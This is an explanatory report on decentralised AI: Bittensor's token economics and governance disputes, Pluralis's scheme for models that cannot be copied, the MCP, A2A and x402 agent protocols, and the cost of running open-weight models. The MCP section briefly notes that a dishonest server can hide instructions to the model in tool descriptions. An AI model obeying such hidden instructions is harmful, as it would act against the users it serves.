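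Validators with larger holdings have more influence. Under the rules in Bittensor's *Emissions*, a validator's weight is the number of the subnet's tokens behind it plus 0.18 for every TAO behind it. People who don't want to run a validator can put their tokens behind someone else's, known as staking, and share its income.

For each miner, the network finds the highest score that validators with at least half of the total weight support, and it cuts any score above that level. Bittensor gives an example with three validators and three miners:

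| | Weight | Miner 1 | Miner 2 | Miner 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validator A's scores | 40 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Validator B's scores | 35 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Validator C's scores | 25 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Highest score with enough support | | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Share of the miners' pay | | 26.1% | 41.0% | 32.8% |

Validator A gave Miner 1 a score of 0.60, perhaps because the same person runs both. Only 40% of the weight supports a score that high, so the network cuts it to 0.20. But if A had 60% of the weight, its scores would become the limit for every miner. The method therefore protects miners only from a biased minority, and anyone who buys enough tokens can gain a majority.

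### Where one day's new tokens go

Bittensor creates half a TAO every 12 seconds, or 3,600 a day. It created twice as many until the currency's first halving in December 2025, as Weiss (2025) reported in Fortune. Bittensor's *Root Reborn* (2026) valued 5.4 million TAO at $1.03 billion in July 2026, or about $189 each. At that price, a day's new TAO was worth around $680,000.

The network first divides the TAO among the subnets. A subnet's share depends on the average price of its token, with a deduction if its owner withholds the miners' pay. Another formula then reduces small shares. If a subnet's share is *s*, the fraction it keeps is

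1 ÷ (1 + (m ÷ s)³)

where *m* is by default the 32nd-highest share. A subnet at that level keeps half of its share. One with twice as much keeps 89%, and one with half as much keeps only 11%. The network then scales up all the results so that they add up to 3,600 TAO.

None of this TAO goes straight to the people who do the work. In a 2026 snapshot, a subnet named Targon received about 271 TAO a day. About a fifth went into a pool where people exchange TAO for Targon's tokens, and the network spent the rest on buying those tokens, which supports their price. Separately, the subnet created 7,200 tokens of its own each day and paid them out:

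| Recipient | Share | Targon tokens per day | Worth in TAO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subnet owner | 18% | 1,296 | 73 |
| Miners | 41% | 2,952 | 167 |
| Validators and their backers | 35.2% | 2,534 | 143 |
| People who staked TAO across the whole network | 5.8% | 418 | 24 |

A miner who needs dollars for electricity has to exchange these tokens for TAO and then sell the TAO. The day's payments were worth about 408 TAO at the snapshot's price, while the network's own purchases came to only about 214. If everyone had sold their payments that day, the price would have dropped unless outsiders bought.

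Bitcoin's miners receive all of the new coins, but Bittensor's receive only 41% of a subnet's payments by default. Since October 2026, subnet owners have been able to change the division once a week, according to Bittensor's *Network upgrades, in order*. They can take up to 33%, must leave at least 33% for miners, and can give validators at most 50%. Owners can collect their share without running the subnet. According to Astrid Intelligence's *Subnet 127 update*, the publicly listed company keeps the owner's key while a team called Zils operates the subnet.

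### Customers and token holders

Customers who pay for answers bring in money from outside. Newly issued tokens have value only because other people are willing to buy or keep them, and each one dilutes the existing tokens. Bittensor issues about 1.3 million TAO a year on top of the existing 11.2 million, so someone who simply holds TAO would see their share of the total shrink by about a tenth in a year. Token holders are therefore paying the miners, much as a start-up's investors pay its staff before it has customers.

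The payment formula doesn't include sales. A subnet with no customers still gets paid if its token has a good price, and having customers increases a subnet's payment only if their business makes people want the token. Subnets' sales take place mostly outside the blockchain, so its public records can't show how much of their income comes from customers.

A formula based on trading also rewards people for trading well. From November 2025 to June 2026, each subnet's share depended on the TAO people put into its token minus the TAO they took out, according to Learn Bittensor's *Emission*. Teams could raise their own pay by buying their own tokens. In May, TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor’s Most Aggressive Governance Roadmap Yet* reported that a new version had closed this loophole, and the next month the network went back to basing pay on price. A planned upgrade would create service credits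 that customers get by destroying a subnet's tokens. Customers' spending would then at least reduce the token supply, which benefits token holders.

Issuing tokens to attract suppliers before there are customers is a reasonable way to start a network, but the subsidy is scheduled to shrink. At the present rate, the next TAO halving is about three and a half years away. It will halve the amount of TAO that the network puts into subnets' pools and spends on their tokens. The subnet tokens that miners receive also halve, on a separate schedule that depends on how many each subnet has issued. As these payments fall, either the tokens will have to rise in value or customers will have to make up the difference.

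### How concentrated are the holdings?

Token holdings determine influence over scores, so their distribution matters. *Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) analyses 6.7 million daily records of 121,567 wallets in 64 subnets, from March 2023 to 12 February 2025. One of its measures is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every wallet holds the same amount and close to 1 if one wallet holds almost everything.

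| Measure | Tokens staked | Rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient, average subnet | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| Share of the richest 1% of wallets, median subnet | 90% | 24% |
| Herfindahl–Hirschman index, average subnet | 1,377 | 623 |

In all but three Bittensor subnets, the richest 1% of wallets held more than half of the staked tokens. In over half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets could together have controlled the scoring. The concentration index, converted here to the scale that competition authorities use, is about the same as for the ownership of AI computing power, even though Bittensor presents itself as an alternative to that concentration.

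Some of these figures probably overstate the concentration. Most of the wallets belonged to miners, who need few tokens to do their work, so the richest 1% consisted largely of validators. Among validators alone, the richest 1% held 66% in the median subnet. A validator's holdings can also include tokens that many other people have staked with it. But one person can own several wallets, which would make the real concentration higher. Lui and Sun work for FLock.io, which has its own decentralised AI network.

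Lui and Sun also found that miners' rewards had a correlation of 0.5 to 0.8 with their holdings in most subnets, but only 0.1 to 0.3 with their performance scores. They conclude that economic power translates directly into earnings, which is true of validators because the rules pay them according to their weight. Among miners, though, the correlation could arise because those who earn a lot and keep their tokens end up with large holdings. The performance score is also weak evidence of quality, because it measures how far validators agree about a miner.

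Larger and older subnets were less concentrated. Lui and Sun propose spreading control further by capping the holdings that count toward each wallet's influence at the 88th percentile. In their tests, this raised the number of wallets needed for a majority, but a rich holder could get around the cap by opening more wallets.

Their data stop the day before Bittensor introduced subnet tokens, which changed how people gain influence. TAO now counts for only 18% of its amount in a subnet's scoring, so controlling a subnet requires its own tokens. The change may have spread influence or just moved it to other large holders.

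### The Covenant AI dispute

On 9 April 2026, a few weeks after its run had made Bittensor better known, Covenant AI left the network. Its founder, Sam Dare, wrote that Bittensor had promised builders that no single entity controlled it and that the promise was "a lie". The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that Dare accused Jacob Steeves, the co-founder of Bittensor, of suspending payments to Covenant AI's subnets, removing the team's power to moderate its own channels, withdrawing support for its infrastructure and selling large amounts of its tokens, with the sales timed to pressure the company. Dare also alleged that Steeves effectively controlled the three-person group that approves changes to the network. The price of TAO fell from $338 to $285 within two hours.

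Steeves answered the next day. "I do not have the ability to suspend emissions," he wrote, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). He said he had sold some of his tokens in Covenant AI's three subnets because the subnets weren't running and were withholding nearly all of the miners' pay, and that the sales came to less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams. He also said he had briefly stopped Dare from deleting posts because Dare was removing honest criticism, and that he didn't know what the complaint about infrastructure meant. He did not reply to the accusation that he controlled the three-person group.

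Both men could be right about the payments. In April 2026 a subnet's income still depended on how much TAO people were putting into its token or taking out, so any large holder could reduce it by selling, with no special power. Steeves acknowledged that his sales had affected payments in the same way as anyone else's, and called this an ordinary right of every holder. But a co-founder who has invested heavily in a subnet can affect its income far more by selling than a miner can, and other holders watch what he sells.

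Public records support part of Dare's wider accusation. Bittensor's main network gives full control to the holders of three keys, any two of whom can change the rules. In an earlier roadmap, Bittensor called this a "centralized model" that had helped the network get started. The records don't show whether Steeves could tell the other keyholders what to do.

Some Bittensor users criticised Dare for leaving without warning, since people who had bought his subnets' tokens lost money. Covenant-72B was unaffected because its weights were already public.

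### What has changed since

Steeves announced on the evening of the departure that Bittensor would invent "lock-based subnet ownership". *The V431 Upgrade* (Arbos, 2026) described the first working version in July. People can lock a subnet's tokens in support of a key and build up "conviction", a score that grows the longer the tokens stay locked. If a subnet was more than a year old and total conviction exceeded 10% of its tokens, ownership passed to the key with the most conviction.

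This had a flaw, because everyone's locked tokens counted towards the 10%, including the current owner's. An owner who locked tokens to defend a subnet could thus help a challenger reach the threshold. In August the network changed the rule so that a single key needs more than 18% on its own. Bittensor's *Conviction locks* gives the example of a subnet with 6 million eligible tokens, where a challenger needs more than 1.08 million. If somebody permanently locks 1.2 million, the conviction after *t* days is

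1.2 million × (1 − e^(−t ÷ 43))

and passes the threshold after about 100 days. Token holders can now replace an owner who leaves or neglects a subnet, which they couldn't do when Covenant AI left. The same rule would let a rich outsider take over a subnet that somebody else had built.

In early December 2026, changes to Bittensor's main network still needed approval from two of the three keyholders, according to Bittensor's *Release process*. Anyone can check that the software they approve matches the published code, which makes secret changes harder. Bittensor released about a dozen upgrades between July and October, several of which changed who gets paid. In May, Steeves had promised that voting on the blockchain would begin that summer, and he planned to dissolve the Opentensor Foundation, the organisation behind Bittensor. But according to Bittensor's *Governance*, "There is no on-chain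 voting today", and the network has removed an older voting body, the senate.

Learn Bittensor's *Governance Plan* describes the planned replacement for this system. An appointed group of up to 20 people could make proposals, and two of the three keyholders would have to approve each one. A second group of up to 32 people could then review it for a day or two, with 16 seats for the largest holders and 16 for the owners of the subnets with the highest token prices. The proposal would pass unless at least 51% of this second group voted against it.

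That would limit the keyholders' power, because they could no longer change the rules against the wishes of most large investors and subnet owners. But miners would get no seats for the computing they supplied. They would still have to rely on being able to leave, as the peers in Covenant-72B did.

### Charging for a model that nobody can copy

Pluralis wants to pay contributors from sales instead. If every contributor can keep a copy of the model, any of them can sell access to it, and competition will push the price down to the cost of running it, leaving nothing to repay the training. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage et al., 2026) proposes a way for people to train and run a model together without any of them getting all of its weights.

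Splitting the model into stages, as Pluralis did in its 2026 run, isn't enough to prevent a contributor from copying all of it. They could copy one stage, leave, then return under another name and copy the next. The proposed defence is to keep changing the stages so that copies from different times don't fit together.

Suppose a model has two stages, each with a single weight. The first multiplies its input by 6 and the second by 0.5, so an input of 1 gives 3. The machine with the first stage picks a random number, say 4, and sends it to the machine with the second. The first machine multiplies its weight by 4 to get 24, and the second divides its weight by 4 to get 0.125. The model still gives 3, but a thief who copied the first stage before the change and the second stage after it has weights of 6 and 0.125, which give 0.75.

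In a real model the weights form matrices, and the random number becomes a random matrix T that has an inverse:

V × U = (V × T) × (T⁻¹ × U)

V is the last matrix of one stage, and U is the first matrix of the next. Both machines delete T after using it. Newcomers have to wait through two changes before they get a stage, because someone who saw the only change between two copies could undo it.

Long and colleagues applied 10,000 of these changes to two small language models, and the models' predictions stayed almost exactly the same. With a change every 30 seconds, running a model took about 3% longer and needed 10% more graphics memory. The researchers also combined mismatched pieces of a model with about 1 billion weights. The combined model initially predicted no better than an untrained one, and retraining it to a modest standard took at least 60% of the computation needed to train one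 from scratch.

A rival already planning to train its own model might be glad to save the other 40%. The tests were also simulations on single machines, not on a network with real attackers. The method gives no protection against someone who holds a machine in every stage at once. Long and colleagues assume that no attacker is big enough to do this, but a model with seven stages requires only seven machines. If the network assigned seven machines to stages at random, they would cover all seven stages about once in 160 attempts, and their owner could leave and rejoin until they did. Pluralis-8B avoided this danger only because Pluralis kept two stages for itself.

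The method also doesn't stop customers from using the model's answers to train a cheaper imitation. Another drawback, which Long and colleagues acknowledge, is that nobody outside the network can inspect the weights or switch the model off.

### Can a network pay its contributors and release the weights?

Covenant AI did both. Renting the peers' hardware would have cost around $2 million over about 69 days, based on Cruz's rental price for the required chips and the speed implied by *Covenant-72B*. Bittensor's newly issued tokens could cover that, because the network issued that much TAO in three days at July's price. Releasing the weights didn't reduce anybody's pay, since the money didn't come from selling access to the model.

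Paying for a frontier model by the same method would be difficult. The TAO issued in a year across all 128 subnets was worth about $250 million at July's price, while a single leading system costs hundreds of millions to develop. Recipients also couldn't sell that much TAO without driving down its price, which had already fallen by 44% between the day Covenant AI left and July. A miner who earned the same number of TAO in July as in early April could pay for only a little over half as much hardware.

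A network can pay contributors and still publish the model if somebody is willing to fund it without getting exclusive use of the model. On Bittensor, the people who buy and hold the tokens do this. A government, a charity or the members of a cooperative could also do it. Paying contributors conflicts with publishing the model only if the network has to recover its costs from users, as Pluralis hopes to. Such a network could still keep the weights private for a year or two, until it had repaid the contributors, and then publish them.

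Each arrangement also gives contributors a different stake. Covenant AI's peers got tokens that might lose their value and a model that nobody can take away. In a network like the one Pluralis plans, contributors would own a claim on future income, but they could use the model only as long as the network kept running and they had access to it.

### What the internet's protocols didn't have to do

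TCP/IP had no mechanism for paying participants. A university that connected could immediately reach all the others, and a local provider earned money from its subscribers, so neither needed a reward from the network. But someone who adds a graphics card to an AI training run gets almost no benefit from its small contribution, and if the weights will be public, they can download the model without helping. Volunteers may help anyway, as Folding@home's did, but so far they have not sustained this at the scale AI would need.

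The early internet had large costs that no customer would have covered, including research and national backbones such as the NSFNET, and the public paid most of them. Berkeley's programmers and Berners-Lee already had salaries, so their employers could give the software away without anyone losing their income.

A network that pays strangers for AI work needs somebody to score the work, decide how much the scores are worth, and change the formula when people find ways to exploit it. Whoever does this has power over everyone else's income. The people who ran the internet's standards bodies had no such power over the people who used the protocols, because nobody had to judge whether a packet deserved payment. Public funding did have gatekeepers, who kept most businesses off the NSF's backbone for years, but their control ended when the subsidy did. A network that pays in its own tokens needs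 somebody to run the payments for as long as it operates.

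## Could open protocols for AI agents do what TCP/IP did?

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out the steps of a task, such as searching, filling in forms or buying something, with little supervision. Agents often need data and services that belong to somebody else, and several open protocols now specify how agents can reach them. These protocols are the nearest thing in AI to TCP/IP, which let networks exchange packets while each owner kept and paid for its own equipment. The agent protocols likewise connect separately owned systems, so nobody has to pool graphics cards, score strangers' contributions to model training or reward those contributions with crypto tokens.

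USV likens the new protocols to Lego bricks and argues that services "risk withering" if they stay closed to agents. Singh and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab want AI to have standards at several layers, as the internet does, so that anyone who follows them can take part.

### One task from start to finish

Suppose a home buyer asks an AI agent for a flood-risk report on a house, and a small surveying firm sells such reports for 30 cents. The agent has to find the firm, learn what it offers, establish both parties' identities, request the report and pay for it.

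Finding the firm is the least settled step. People usually connect an agent to a service by entering its address or choosing it from a list that their AI company controls. Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that lets one organisation's agent work with another's, is more open. The firm puts a file called an agent card at a fixed path on its website. The card describes what the firm's agent can do and how to connect to it, and any agent that knows the firm's web address can fetch it.

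An agent still needs a directory to find the firm if it has no record of it. NANDA, a project at the MIT Media Lab, proposes a small shared index that links each agent's name to a signed description stored elsewhere. Like the domain name system, this raises the question of who runs the index. Singh and colleagues also suggest that a network of "resource-rich super-nodes" could hold bad actors to account. Whoever ran those nodes would have a lot of power over everyone else, the kind of shift in control that Nottingham warned about.

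The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in 2024 to connect AI applications to tools and data, lets the agent learn what the firm offers. When the agent asks for a list of tools, the firm's MCP server returns each tool's name, description and required inputs. The agent's model reads the descriptions as ordinary text and picks a tool, so nobody has to write a program for this particular firm. But a dishonest server operator can hide instructions to the model in the descriptions.

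The agent also needs to know that it has reached the real firm. A2A lets the firm sign its card so the agent can check that the card came from a recognised signer and hasn't been altered, according to *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*. Signing is optional, and a signature can't show that the firm is honest.

MCP uses OAuth, an IETF standard, to let the firm know whom the agent is acting for. The buyer logs in on the firm's own page, and the firm gives the agent a credential with limited powers, so the agent never handles the password. MCP is also changing how applications identify themselves. An application can publish its details at a web address and use that address as its name, instead of registering with every server separately. In 2025 the IETF set up another working group, Web Bot Auth, to standardise how automated programs sign their requests, so that a website can tell whose agent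 is visiting.

The agent can then request the report by sending the tool's name and the address of the house. Since the protocol's 28 July release (Model Context Protocol, 2026), every request carries the protocol version and the application's identity and abilities. Any of the firm's machines can therefore answer it without a record of earlier requests, much as a router can forward a packet by its label alone. If there are two flats at the address, the server replies that it needs more input, and the agent asks the buyer and sends the request again with the answer. For a job that takes days, the firm might have its own agent, and the two agents could use A2A to hand over the work and report progress.

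The agent can pay through x402, a protocol from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase. It is named after "402 Payment Required", a response code that the web's designers reserved decades ago but hardly anybody used. The server answers the request with this code, a price and an account to pay. The agent signs a payment of 30 cents in a stablecoin, a crypto token meant to stay worth a dollar, and repeats the request with the payment attached. A service called a facilitator can check the payment and record it on a blockchain, and then the server sends the report. The buyer needs no card, and the firm avoids card fees, which could easily use up the whole 30 cents. A small seller can charge strangers from its first day, as on Minitel.

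### Who uses them?

MCP has spread furthest. In December 2025 its developers counted more than 97 million monthly downloads of their software kits and 10,000 active servers, according to Model Context Protocol's *MCP joins Agentic AI Foundation* (2025). By July 2026 downloads were close to half a billion a month. Companies' systems often download the same kit automatically and repeatedly, so these figures are a poor measure of the number of users. Anthropic's competitors have adopted its protocol, which is stronger evidence of its spread. ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot can all connect to MCP servers.

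More than 150 organisations support A2A, and Google, Microsoft and Amazon have built it into their cloud platforms (Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026)). But Lumar, a company that checks websites for technical problems, could not identify anyone publishing an A2A agent card on the open web (Lumar's *A2A agent card*). For now, A2A seems to connect agents mostly within and between large companies.

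Published figures for x402 vary widely. In April 2026, Genfinity (2026) cited the project's dashboard as showing 75 million transactions over 30 days, worth $24.24 million, or about 32 cents each. That is 2.5 million transactions a day, but Unchained's *x402 Foundation Joins Linux Foundation With Backing From Google, Microsoft and Amazon* put the daily number at only about 54,900, and Genfinity also gives a recent weekly total of 156,000. The sources may be counting different blockchains or different kinds of transaction. Even by the highest figures, the 22,000 sellers would have averaged only about $1,100 each for the month.

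### How they score as protocols

Thaler and Aboba's main factors for early success can also serve to compare the agent protocols.

| Factor | MCP | A2A | x402 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful to early adopters | Yes | Mainly to companies with agents from several suppliers | To sellers of cheap services, if buyers hold stablecoins |
| Gradual adoption | Yes | Harder, since both agents need it | Harder, but sellers can keep other payment methods |
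| Open code and specification | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Free to implement | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Outsiders can propose changes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

MCP meets an obvious need. If 20 AI applications each had to connect to 500 services, developers would have to write 10,000 connectors. With a common protocol, they would need 520 pieces of software, one for each application and service. A programmer who writes an MCP server for their own files benefits immediately, even if nobody else uses it. In this respect, MCP is more like the web than like IPv4.

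All three protocols use the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone implement them, including in commercial products, without applying or paying. They avoid the royalties and entrance fees that held back WAP. However, x402 competes with the Machine Payments Protocol, which the payment company Stripe and the investor Paradigm created and which OpenAI, Anthropic and Visa support. Stripe also backs x402. A seller may have to support both protocols or lose some customers.

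An open payment protocol can also depend heavily on one company's service. Coinbase runs a free facilitator that most x402 users rely on by default. BIIA's *x402 Foundation Launches Under Linux Foundation With 40 Members* questions whether the protocol can stay neutral under those conditions. Anyone may run another facilitator, just as anyone may run a mail server.

### Who can change them?

Each protocol began at one company and moved to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects. Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new fund there, in December 2025. Google published A2A in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June, and in August 2026 A2A joined MCP in the Agentic AI Foundation, which has more than 250 members (Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026)). Coinbase finished transferring x402 to a separate x402 Foundation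 in July 2026, according to the Linux Foundation (2026).

These moves had a limited effect on how MCP is governed. Anthropic announced in *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing of the Agentic AI Foundation* that MCP's governance model would "remain unchanged". The foundation's board handles strategy, budget and membership, Techzine reports, while MCP's maintainers decide what the protocol contains.

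Anyone may propose a change to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), but a working group or the core maintainers must sponsor it before it gets a formal review. The core maintainers meet every two weeks to discuss proposals and vote. Two lead maintainers, whose role is called "Benevolent Dictator for Life" in the MCP governance rules, can veto any decision and appoint or remove core maintainers. Under those rules, only the lead maintainers can propose changes to this structure, though two-thirds of the core maintainers and the Linux Foundation's project company must then approve them.

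Maintainers hold their positions as individuals, and no company has a reserved seat. However, one lead maintainer, David Soria Parra, co-invented MCP at Anthropic, and the other, Den Delimarsky, works there, according to the maintainers' April update (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The core maintainers include an engineer from Amazon. A similar arrangement has worked well for other open-source projects, including the programming language Python for many years, and a small group can fix mistakes quickly. Control of MCP is still more concentrated than control of the IETF, where no individual has a permanent veto.

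A2A's steering committee has drawn its members from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and other backers. The x402 Foundation handles business governance and funding but leaves technical work open to any contributor, according to the Linux Foundation's *The x402 Foundation*.

Users who dislike a change can copy any of these protocols and develop their own version, but that version would be of little use unless others switched too. MCP's maintainers have promised to keep features working for at least 12 months after deciding to retire them, which gives developers time to adapt but no vote on the decision. The July 2026 release was frustrating for developers because it removed the opening exchange and the sessions that many servers had used.

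### Amazon and the shopping agents

An open protocol can't force anyone to respond to an agent's requests. Perplexity, an AI search company, has a browser, Comet, with an assistant that can shop for its user. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that it would not allow the company's AI products in its store, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Perplexity declined to label the assistant's requests in a way that would have let Amazon recognise and block them.

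Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under federal and Californian anti-hacking laws. On 9 March 2026 a judge ordered Perplexity to keep its assistant out of Amazon accounts, reasoning that a customer's permission did not override Amazon's refusal (Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026)). An appeals court paused the order that month and threw it out on 4 August.

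The appeal depended on which computers had contacted Amazon. Comet runs on the user's own machine and requests pages from Amazon like any other browser (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and gets instructions back. The court accepted that those servers never contacted Amazon's, so it held that the user was accessing the store and that the assistant was only a tool.

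This is a real but narrow victory for agents. The judges wrote that they were not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and a court might rule differently on an agent that runs its browser on its maker's servers. Amazon also remained free to enforce its terms of service. Ropes & Gray cite the case of hiQ, a company that persuaded the same appeals court that collecting public LinkedIn pages was not hacking. LinkedIn then won on its user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent ban.

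The appeals court left its ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Ten days later, Amazon blocked Meta's new agent, Muse, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from it. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon complained that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta said at launch that Muse can't see passwords. The day after blocking Muse, Amazon filed a new complaint against Perplexity based on contract law. It also plans to block agents from Google and OpenAI, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026).

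Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison is a good argument for making agents identify themselves, since a shop has to deal with fraud and disputed orders, but a weaker one for a ban, because the agent is using the customer's own account and Amazon still makes the sale. Amazon also has a commercial motive. Perplexity told the appeals court that Amazon wanted to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with advertisements, Law360 reports.

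Amazon's cloud business is a top-tier member of the Agentic AI Foundation, and Amazon belongs to the x402 Foundation, so it can help develop the agent protocols while keeping other companies' agents out of its store. Comet got in without MCP by using the website Amazon had built for people, and Amazon had trouble stopping it partly because its requests looked like a person's. If signed requests become common, it will be easier for websites to admit agents they trust, but also to refuse agents that identify themselves honestly.

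AI companies can also refuse customers, as Anthropic did with Windsurf. MCP makes such a refusal less disruptive, because a company that has built an MCP server for Claude can connect it to ChatGPT or Gemini without rebuilding it. A business can similarly move its email to another provider.

### A duty to connect?

The FCC had to make AT&T accept modems, and no comparable American rule makes websites admit AI agents. The ACCESS Act, a bill senators first introduced in 2019, would have come close. It would have made large platforms exchange data with competitors and let users appoint another company to manage their accounts, but Congress did not pass it.

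The European Union has gone further with its Digital Markets Act. The largest messaging services, such as WhatsApp, must connect with smaller ones on request. Apple and Google must give other companies' software access to the phone features that their own software uses. In January 2026 the European Commission opened proceedings to specify what this means for AI assistants that compete with Google's on Android. These duties could help a rival assistant work properly on a phone, but they wouldn't give it access to shops.

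A general duty to admit agents would be hard to justify for a small retailer, whose customers can easily go elsewhere. The case is stronger for a platform that many people can't avoid, as it was for the telephone network. Even then, the platform would need to be able to turn away agents that commit fraud or overload its servers. The FCC's registration scheme for telephone equipment is a possible model, since it meant AT&T no longer decided which equipment could connect to its network.

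## What stake do open models, shared inference and public computers offer?

Agent protocols connect people to AI services that somebody else runs. People can also download a model and run it themselves, pool money to pay for one, or use a model that a government or donor paid to train. All of these options already exist without networks of strangers' machines to train the models, but the people who benefit rarely make the main decisions.

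### What the weights give their holder

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the roughly 2.8 trillion weights of its model Kimi K3. Anyone with the files and the hardware can run K3 privately, so a hospital could use it without sending patients' records to another company. People who run their own copy can also study it, train it further on their own text and, if the licence allows, sell access to the result. They can keep using it if Moonshot raises its prices or goes bankrupt, and a government can't withdraw their copies with one letter, as one did with Fable 5.

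Holders of the weights don't get the text that Moonshot trained the model on, so they can't rebuild it or check whether that text included the questions in an exam. They also have no say in the next version. Moonshot's newer model, K3.1 Pro, is K3 with much more reinforcement learning. The company removed cybersecurity material from the later stages of training because it was going to publish the weights, according to PyTorchKR's *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026), a Korean summary of the release. The model's score on Moonshot's own test of exploiting software flaws fell from 90.5% to 81.0%. Removing the material may have been a sensible precaution, but Moonshot decided alone, and a security firm that wants those skills for defence will have to restore them with its own data.

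### How far behind are open models?

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) finds when a publicly available closed model first matched each open model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was K3.1 Pro, and Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

K3.1 Pro's lag had been only 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November. By this measure, a model's lag grows by one day every day, so people with downloaded weights keep pace only if somebody continues to publish better ones. If no company released a stronger open model for a year after K3.1 Pro, the lag would reach 429 days.

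Other measurements give longer lags. Using its own index, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a gap of six to seven months on cybersecurity tasks.

An average also hides large differences between tasks. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, against 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. But PyTorchKR notes that K3.1 Pro scored only 31.5% on a test of rebuilding whole programs, where a closed model scored 65.0%. On HLE-Diamond, a set of hard academic questions, it scored 39.4% without tools, against 65.8%. Someone who needs help with everyday programming may hardly notice the gap, while a researcher with harder problems probably will. The laboratories may also have stronger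 models that outsiders can't use.

### What it costs to run Kimi K3

K3's files take up 1,561 gigabytes, according to Hyperstack, which rents out AI chips. That is slightly more than the 1,536 gigabytes of memory on eight Nvidia B200 chips, but eight of the newer B300s have 2,304. Spheron, another rental company, charged $53.92 an hour for eight B300s on 12 November 2026, or about $39,000 for a 30-day month. That was a "spot" price, which means the owner can usually take the machines back at short notice. The older H100 also works, but K3 needs 32 of them, which together rent for $64 an hour from Hyperstack or $70.40 from Spheron. K3.1 Pro should need about the same hardware, since it is a further-trained version of the same model.

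Moonshot charges $2 per million tokens that K3.1 Pro reads and $10 per million that it writes. Suppose somebody uses 200,000 tokens a day, nine-tenths of them for reading:

0.18 × $2 + 0.02 × $10 = $0.56 a day

Renting eight B300s costs $1,294 a day, so about 2,300 such people would have to share them for each to pay as little as Moonshot charges.

Those 2,300 people would use only about 11% of the machine's capacity. SemiAnalysis' *Cheapest GPU for Kimi K3* measured 6,083 tokens a second per B300 on work for coding agents, or about 4.2 billion a day for eight chips. At full capacity, Spheron's price works out to about 31 cents per million tokens.

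SemiAnalysis puts the cost at 10 cents, which implies that a chip costs about $2.20 an hour, roughly a third of what Spheron charges. Both figures are optimistic for ordinary use, because coding agents resend much of the same text, which takes little computation to process, and real customers don't keep a machine equally busy all night. Even so, a large university could plausibly save money by running K3, though it would be very expensive for one person.

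### Why inference is easier to share than training

Machines that train a model together have to keep synchronizing their weights, but in inference one customer's answer doesn't depend on anybody else's. A request of 2,000 tokens is about 8 kilobytes of text, which any home connection can carry. If a supplier's machine fails, the network can send the request to another supplier. In Covenant-72B, a twenty-first peer had to displace an existing one, but a new inference supplier doesn't have to if there are enough customers. In this respect, inference is much more like the early market for internet access than training is.

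However, each supplier needs enough memory for the whole model. K3 alone would fill 66 graphics cards with 24 gigabytes each, and customers' text would need more memory. The cards' owners could split the model between 66 homes, but every token would have to pass through all of them before the next one could start. At 30 milliseconds per connection, each token would take about two seconds, whereas SemiAnalysis's test required 50 tokens a second for each user.

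Petals, a volunteer network that researchers launched in 2022, split large models across people's graphics cards. It generated about one token a second from BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights. That speed is tolerable for a short answer but not for an agent that writes thousands of tokens. Home computers are therefore better suited to smaller models that fit on one card, and suppliers of the strongest open models need data-centre hardware.

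### Paid use and subsidised use

Ordinary companies serve open models on a very large scale. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fireworks, which hosts them for business customers, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day in August 2026. That was twice the volume that OpenAI's developer API had handled at the end of March. Open weights made this competition possible, since a host can sell answers from a model it didn't train. But Fireworks is not a permissionless network, because the company decides whose machines to use.

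Gonka and some of Bittensor's subnets are closer to the idea, since they pay outsiders to supply computing. Their prices and volumes can be misleading, because newly issued crypto tokens can pay for part of the service. Suppose an answer costs a supplier 30 cents to produce. The customer pays 10 cents, and the network gives the supplier new tokens worth 25 cents. The supplier makes 5 cents and the customer pays less than the answer costs to produce, so usage grows. If the subsidy then halves, the supplier loses 7.5 cents on every answer and will probably leave unless the price goes up.

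High usage at 10 cents therefore doesn't show that anyone would pay the full 30. Revenue from customers would be better evidence, but Bittensor's public records don't show it.

Reliability is also hard to judge from the number of machines. Resending a failed request helps only if the suppliers don't all share a data centre. Somebody also has to check that each supplier is running the model it advertises. A business that needs guaranteed service will want a company it can hold to a contract, which brings back an intermediary.

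### The Inference Cooperative

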